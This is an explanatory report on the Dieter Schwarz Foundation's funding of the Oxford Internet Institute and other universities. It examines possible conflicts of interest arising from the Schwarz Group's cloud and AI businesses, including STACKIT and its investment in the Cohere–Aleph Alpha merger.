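The projects cover a wide range for programmes on government and work. Hertog's project fits because the AI and Work programme includes unpaid work such as childcare, but one doctoral project was about players who modify video games. This suggests that the OII interpreted the two themes broadly and that the foundation did not insist on a narrow reading. The projects also show no obvious shared bias towards technology companies. Lehdonvirta's was about the dominance of a handful of cloud providers, and Simon's was about the motives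 of AI companies. However, these are descriptions of planned work, and a fair test of the funding's influence would need the results and a list of the rejected proposals. The announcements also don't explain who chose the winners.

The foundation's money also pays for teaching staff. In 2025 the OII advertised for a lecturer in AI, government and policy at £48,235 to £57,255 a year. The lecturer would teach one or two courses a year, typically supervise three to five master's students and contribute to the work with Heilbronn. The research was to support "the responsible and effective use of AI" in government decisions or public services, according to the University of Oxford's *Departmental Research Lecturer in AI, Government & Policy*. That wording assumes that governments will use AI and focuses the research on how they can use it well. A researcher who thought governments should not use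 AI for certain decisions could still apply, but would probably find the advertisement less inviting. The university wrote the advertisement, and there is no evidence that the foundation asked for this emphasis.

Smaller sums went to research assistants. The University of Oxford's 2024 advertisement *Variable Hours Research Assistant* offered up to ten hours of work a week for 11 weeks on a foundation-funded project, led by Lulu Shi and Fabian Stephany, about AI in educational software.

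Being connected with the programmes doesn't necessarily mean that someone is funded by the gift. The OII's list of participants in the government programme includes Claire Leibowicz, a doctoral student whose research is funded by the institute's Shirley Scholarship, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Chris Russell* page. The list also includes people who have left, such as Keegan McBride, now at the Tony Blair Institute. Fabian Braesemann's job title, departmental research lecturer in AI and Work, closely matches the name of the second programme but doesn't establish who pays him.

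The programme money had an end date. The lecturer's contract had to end by 27 October 2026, five years after the agreement began. The advertisement mentioned a "possibility of extension", which could have meant a new gift or money left over from the first one. The October 2026 date has passed, and neither Oxford nor the foundation seems to have announced a renewal. The foundation therefore has more bargaining power over the programmes, which need new money to continue, than over the two professorships, which Oxford already has the money to fund.

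### The partnership with Heilbronn

The work with TUM consists largely of visits, lectures and meetings. TUM Campus Heilbronn's *Joint Global AI Research Hub Partners* describes how Alexander Stolte, a TUM doctoral student, spent six weeks at the OII working on a joint research project. Victoria Nash, the OII's director when the agreement was signed, gave an open lecture on how AI is changing childhood, and Braesemann gave one on whether the personalities of a company's founders affect its success. Researchers from both institutions met for two days at St Hilda's College, Oxford, to discuss topics including language models, content moderation and the future of work.

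The foundation also supported a joint webinar on governments that use technology to control their citizens and companies that use fake followers on social media.

The gift also covers the full cost of a scholarship, according to *Reflections on the Global Technology Forum* (Lien, 2025). Yi-Ting Lien, the first holder, wrote the piece for the OII's website after attending TUM's Global Technology Forum in Heilbronn in November 2025. The OII calls Lien the "inaugural" scholar, so it presumably expects others. The first award came only about a year before the programmes were due to end, so the scholarship may continue after they finish.

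TUM puts more emphasis on business than the OII does. It presents the partnership as a source of insights that strengthen "global competitiveness", and mentions "success factors for companies" alongside AI as a subject the two sides can learn about from each other. This interest is normal for a technical university, but it differs from the "social, ethical and societal impact of AI" that Geilsdoerfer named as the foundation's concern in 2021. An OII researcher whose post includes work with Heilbronn has a reason to look for subjects that suit both institutions.

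### The move to the Schwarzman Centre

The OII moved in autumn 2025 from three buildings on St Giles in central Oxford to the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities. The institute said that a gift from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation had "made possible" the move (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025).

Stephen Schwarzman, the chief executive of the American investment firm Blackstone, paid for much of the building. Despite the similar name, he has no part in the Dieter Schwarz Foundation's gift. His support for the project now totals £185 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford*. None of that money should be counted as a gift to the OII. The building also houses seven humanities faculties, a library, a 500-seat concert hall and the Institute for Ethics in AI, a separate Oxford institute that the university created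 in 2019 when it announced the centre.

It is less clear what the Dieter Schwarz Foundation paid for. The money could have gone towards construction, fitting out the OII's rooms, moving costs or the charges that a department pays for its space. The 2021 agreement described this part of the gift as hosting a node in a global AI hub, which sounds like a research activity, but the OII now says that the move itself established it as a "key node" in the network.

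Money for a building gives a donor little control over what researchers write, but it benefits the whole department, including people who have never applied for a Schwarz project award and whose research is unrelated to AI. Because the benefit is shared so widely, researchers are unlikely to acknowledge the money in their papers.

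## The donor's interests in AI and its gifts to other universities

The Dieter Schwarz Foundation's money comes from Lidl and Kaufland. Both chains belong to the Schwarz Group, which also runs a cloud computing service, owns a minority stake in the German AI company Aleph Alpha and has promised €500 million to the Canadian AI company Cohere. The foundation is separate from the group, but its income depends on the group's profits, so it has an indirect financial interest in some of the subjects that its gift to the OII supports.

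### How the foundation relates to the group

Dieter Schwarz set up the foundation in 1999, and it is legally a non-profit limited company. According to Wikipedia's *Dieter Schwarz Foundation*, its money comes from distributions that Lidl and Kaufland pay through a holding company, Schwarz Beteiligungs GmbH. The article lists the holding company as the foundation's parent, but the foundation could well be the parent, because companies normally pay distributions to their owners.

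The foundation doesn't say in its profile who holds the companies' capital or votes. A foundation with shares would gain from the group's AI business and have more to give away if the group did well. It could direct that business, and would share responsibility for the strategy, only if it also had votes.

Some people with roles at the Dieter Schwarz Foundation have also held positions at a Schwarz company or at a university the foundation funds. An undated version of the foundation's website, with a timeline that ends in July 2022, listed seven members of its shareholders' meeting. One was Hermann Josef Hoffmann, a managing director of the group company Schwarz KG. Another was Ann-Kristin Achleitner, an affiliated professor at TUM, which receives money from the foundation. The others included a former president of Germany's central bank and a former federal research minister.

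The foundation also has its own ambitions in AI. In July 2021, three months before the foundation signed the Oxford agreement, Heilbronn won a state competition to host an AI innovation park, with a bid the foundation had helped present. The foundation's managing director, Reinhold Geilsdoerfer, told 42 Heilbronn's *The Bildungscampus?* that the aim was to build one of Europe's largest "ecosystems" for AI within a few years.

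### The group's cloud and AI business

The group's cloud service, STACKIT, began as a system for its own retail business. The group opened it to outside customers after the service grew quickly and demand emerged for alternatives to American providers, according to Wikipedia's *Schwarz Group*. The group's technology division, Schwarz Digits, markets STACKIT as a "sovereign" cloud, meaning one that gives customers control over their own data and infrastructure. A German ministry that keeps its records with a German company, for example, has less reason to worry that a foreign supplier will cut off the service.

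On 24 April 2026 Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced a plan to combine. Both sell AI to governments and regulated industries such as finance and defence. According to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the group's companies would lead Cohere's next funding round with €500 million (about $600 million) of "structured financing", and the combined business would offer its AI on STACKIT.

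Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a definitive agreement to combine on 16 September. According to Cohere, the combined business will keep the name Cohere and have more than 1,000 employees, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will become chief operating officer when the deal closes. The deal still needed regulatory approval in September, and neither company seems to have announced its completion by early December.

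*Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the only figure for the merger's value. If $20 billion is the price of the whole combined company, and the group spent all of its $600 million on shares at that price, it would get about 3%. The group would presumably also receive something for its existing stake in Aleph Alpha. But structured financing can include loans, and the April announcement doesn't say what share of Cohere the group would get.

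The deal may benefit STACKIT more than it benefits the shareholding. A European ministry that bought the joint service would pay for both Cohere's models and the STACKIT servers they run on.

### Where the group's interests meet the OII's research

The group's interests overlap most with the OII's programme on AI, government and policy, because it wants to sell AI and cloud services to governments. It also lobbies on the subject. In November 2025 one of its companies, Schwarz Corporate Affairs, registered its work on the "Deutschland-Stack", a planned set of sovereign IT systems for German public administration. The entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *Aufbau des Deutschland-Stacks* (2026), says the company is following discussions on how to build the system and meet its requirements. Research that made officials more confident about using AI would tend to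 enlarge the government market for these services.

Digital sovereignty is a second overlap. The foundation's money supports Vili Lehdonvirta's project at the OII on why computing is moving into a few companies' data centres. If the project found that European governments rely too heavily on American cloud companies, STACKIT's sales staff could quote that finding to customers. A finding that European providers cost more and offered little extra security would hurt STACKIT's business. A researcher with no connection to the foundation could reach either conclusion.

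Stricter AI regulation could raise costs for the AI companies the group invests in. But Cohere and Aleph Alpha advertise compliance with local law as a reason to choose them, so strict European rules might also help them against American competitors. Lobbyregister's *Schwarz Corporate Solutions KG* (2025) lists 17 areas of interest that another group company declared in August 2025, and AI regulation isn't among them. That company spent between €940,001 and €950,000 on lobbying in the year to February 2025. Its five specific proposals concerned packaging, a plastics levy, visas for skilled workers, electricity connections and digital tax returns.

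The same entry does list the labour market and labour law, which are relevant to the OII's other programme, on AI and work. The group had 604,000 employees and 14,500 shops at the end of February 2026, according to Schwarz Group's *Geschäftsjahreszahlen 2025 der Unternehmen der Schwarz Gruppe* (2026). Research on automation in shops and warehouses could therefore affect how the public and legislators see the group as an employer, even if the research doesn't mention Lidl.

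These are overlaps of interest. The published rules for the two Oxford posts and the project announcements contain no evidence that the foundation influenced the design or findings of any OII study, but the university wrote these documents, so they would be unlikely to include such evidence. The gift can't have been a response to the group's deal with Cohere, because the group committed its money four and a half years after the foundation signed the Oxford agreement.

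The later investments make the gift harder for readers to interpret. Someone who sees "Dieter Schwarz Foundation" in a paper's acknowledgements may know that Schwarz owns Lidl, but probably won't connect the name with a company that sells cloud services to governments. An author could follow the usual disclosure rules and still leave the reader unaware of the donor's most relevant interest.

### The agreements with Munich, Zurich and St. Gallen

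Oxford is one of several universities that the foundation supports, and the gifts to Munich and Zurich involve many more posts:

| University | Agreement | What the foundation pays for | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUM | 2018 | 20 professorships in management, 13 of them in Heilbronn | 30 years initially |
| TUM | 2020 | 11 professorships in informatics, 9 of them in Heilbronn | 30 years initially |
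| Oxford (OII) | 2021 | Two associate professorships, two research programmes and other activities | No end date for the posts, five years for the programmes |
| TUM | 2022 | 10 more professorships | Long-term |
| ETH Zurich | 2025 | 20 professorships, 15 of them in Heilbronn, and new buildings | 30 years |
| St. Gallen | 2026 | A study of sovereign cloud services | Five years |

The three Munich agreements bring the total there to 41 professorships (TUM, 2022). The first agreement made TUM's management school by far the largest university business department in Germany.

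TUM says that the foundation gets nothing in return. Its president at the time, Wolfgang Herrmann, said the foundation would have no influence "of any kind on academic directions, appointments or curricula" (TUM, 2018). He added that professors would keep their constitutional freedom to decide what to research. Clifford Chance (2018), the law firm that advised the university, also described the gift as free of conditions. TUM's *Dieter Schwarz Stiftung to fund 11 more professorships*, on the 2020 agreement, says that the university's fundraising code bars funders from influencing research and teaching in any way.

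Even so, the foundation had considerable influence before TUM appointed anyone. Gunther Friedl, then dean of the management school, said in Politische Studien's *Der Teilchenbeschleuniger* (2018) that the foundation had brought the idea of a Heilbronn campus to the university. The first agreement put most of the new professors in the foundation's home region and focused their work on digitalisation, family businesses and start-ups. Geilsdoerfer said local companies would benefit most. TUM was free to refuse, and nothing suggests that the foundation chose individual professors, but the foundation helped determine which subjects TUM expanded and where.

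Friedl, who spoke for the university about the gift, now helps run the foundation that made it. He appears as dean in the university's photograph of the 2018 signing, and by February 2026 he was one of the foundation's managing directors. It is unclear exactly when he changed jobs or whether he takes part in decisions about his former faculty. Foundations often hire people who know universities well, and there is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as dean.

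ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, first signed a declaration of intent with the foundation. At that stage, half of the 20 professorships were to be in Heilbronn, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *German-Swiss research centre for digital transformation planned*. By the campus's opening ceremony in July 2026, the split was 15 in Heilbronn and 5 in Zurich, according to SRF's *Lidl finanziert ETH*. The Heilbronn professors will work on data science, AI and cybersecurity, according to Noerr (2025), the foundation's law firm. The first students are due in autumn 2027 at the earliest.

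The St. Gallen agreement comes closest to the group's business. In January 2026 the foundation agreed to fund a five-year study at the university on how to build sovereign cloud infrastructure, a market in which STACKIT competes. The researchers will examine the views of cloud providers and users, and aim to produce models that politicians and businesses can apply. In *HSG secures financial support from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation* (2026), an article by the regional business promotion agency SGBA, Friedl says that courses based on the results will take the knowledge "straight to the decision-makers of tomorrow".

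If STACKIT had paid for this study, it would clearly be what Yochai Benkler objected to in 2019, a company funding research on the policy questions at the core of its business. The foundation is a charity and may simply share the common European worry about dependence on American technology, but the study could help create demand for a product sold by the companies that finance the foundation. The OII's programmes are much broader, and most of their projects have no such direct link to something the group sells.

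### Criticism and the universities' replies

German newspapers were questioning the foundation's role before the first Munich agreement. In August 2016, a headline in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung called universities Lidl's "extended workbench", and Wikipedia's page on the foundation cites the article for concerns that the foundation might influence higher education policy in Baden-Württemberg. In December 2017, the left-leaning daily taz ran two reports under headlines that translate as "A bulk pack of professorships" and "The university is brought to you by Lidl". The first report's summary said that TUM saw no problem with the gift, and the second's said that the new Heilbronn campus had caused some controversy. The state parliament also debated the arrival of a Bavarian university in Baden-Württemberg.

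Christian Kreiß, a professor at Aalen University who wrote a book on "bought research", made a broader criticism. He argued that all 20 professorships were in business administration and belonged to the mainstream of the subject, which accepts profit maximisation as a principle (Handelszeitung, 2018). TUM's promise of academic freedom doesn't answer this, because even if every professor were entirely free, the gift would still produce more research on how to run companies, and none on, say, the bargaining power of their staff, unless one of them happened to choose it. The criticism resembles the argument about industrial selection, applied to a whole faculty. It fits the 2021 gift to Oxford less well, because the OII posts cover subjects including the effects of AI on workers and the state.

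Kreiß estimated the cost of the Munich professorships at more than €100 million. For 20 posts over 30 years, €100 million is about €167,000 per post per year. The real cost is probably a good deal higher, since the agreement also covers equipment, running costs and buildings.

Another controversy involved Geilsdoerfer, who had begun working for the foundation while still acting president of Baden-Württemberg's Cooperative State University, which has a campus in Heilbronn. He faced allegations of improperly accepting advantages for the foundation's benefit. Public prosecutors in Stuttgart and Heilbronn completely rejected the allegations, according to Wikipedia.

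Published criticism in Switzerland is harder to find. ETH's president, Joël Mesot, defended the partnership by saying it would let the university develop its work, particularly on AI, further than its regular funding and structures would allow. That is a good reason to want the money, but it has no bearing on the donor's influence.

The contracts themselves would be better evidence than either side's statements, but the full texts don't seem to be public. The assurances about appointments and research topics come from TUM and its lawyers, and they don't mention publication separately. A case at the University of Mainz, which had received €150 million from a different donor, the Boehringer Ingelheim Foundation, shows why the contracts matter. In 2016 a court allowed a journalist to inspect Mainz's contracts with the foundation, and the university then admitted that it had made mistakes in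 them, according to taz. In an earlier case a court let the University of Cologne keep its agreement with the drug company Bayer secret, so German universities can't always be made to disclose such terms.

Oxford is more open in one respect, because its regulation for the two associate professorships is public. But it hasn't published the gift agreement behind the posts, which would show whether the foundation has any say over the research programmes.

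### How far a retail fortune is from the AI industry

The best argument for the Oxford gift, whatever the Schwarz Group invests in, is that it provides stable posts. Many OII posts depend on grants, so the people in them have to keep finding projects that someone will fund. Carl-Benedikt Frey and Chris Russell don't have to do this to keep their jobs. They can spend years on a difficult question or publish something the donor dislikes, and the foundation can't take back money that Oxford already holds.

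A second argument, which has some merit, is that money from supermarkets is safer than money from Google or OpenAI. The €500 million for Cohere is less than 0.3% of the group's annual sales of €185.6 billion, so the group's fortune hardly depends on AI at present. The foundation also has no obvious reason to discourage research on the harms of American chatbots or social media.

But the group competes with American technology companies in some markets, so it could gain from research that criticises them, just as Oracle stood to gain from criticism of Google. It also has ties to these rivals, and announced a partnership with Google in a 2024 press release. The share of sales understates how much AI matters to the group's plans. The heads of Schwarz Digits called building this kind of infrastructure "a strategic necessity" when they announced the Cohere investment.

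The strength of the second argument therefore depends on the research. The group's cloud business is irrelevant to a study of how parents use monitoring apps. For a paper advising ministries on which AI systems to buy, the group's interest as a supplier is about as close to the subject as DeepMind's was to research on accountable algorithms, except that a charity stands between the company and the researcher. In such papers, OII researchers could state that their funder's income comes from a group that sells cloud and AI services.

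The same point applies to any renewal of the two research programmes. In 2021 the OII accepted money from a foundation whose wealth came from retail. If it accepts more now, the money will come from a foundation backed by companies that also sell AI to the governments OII researchers advise.
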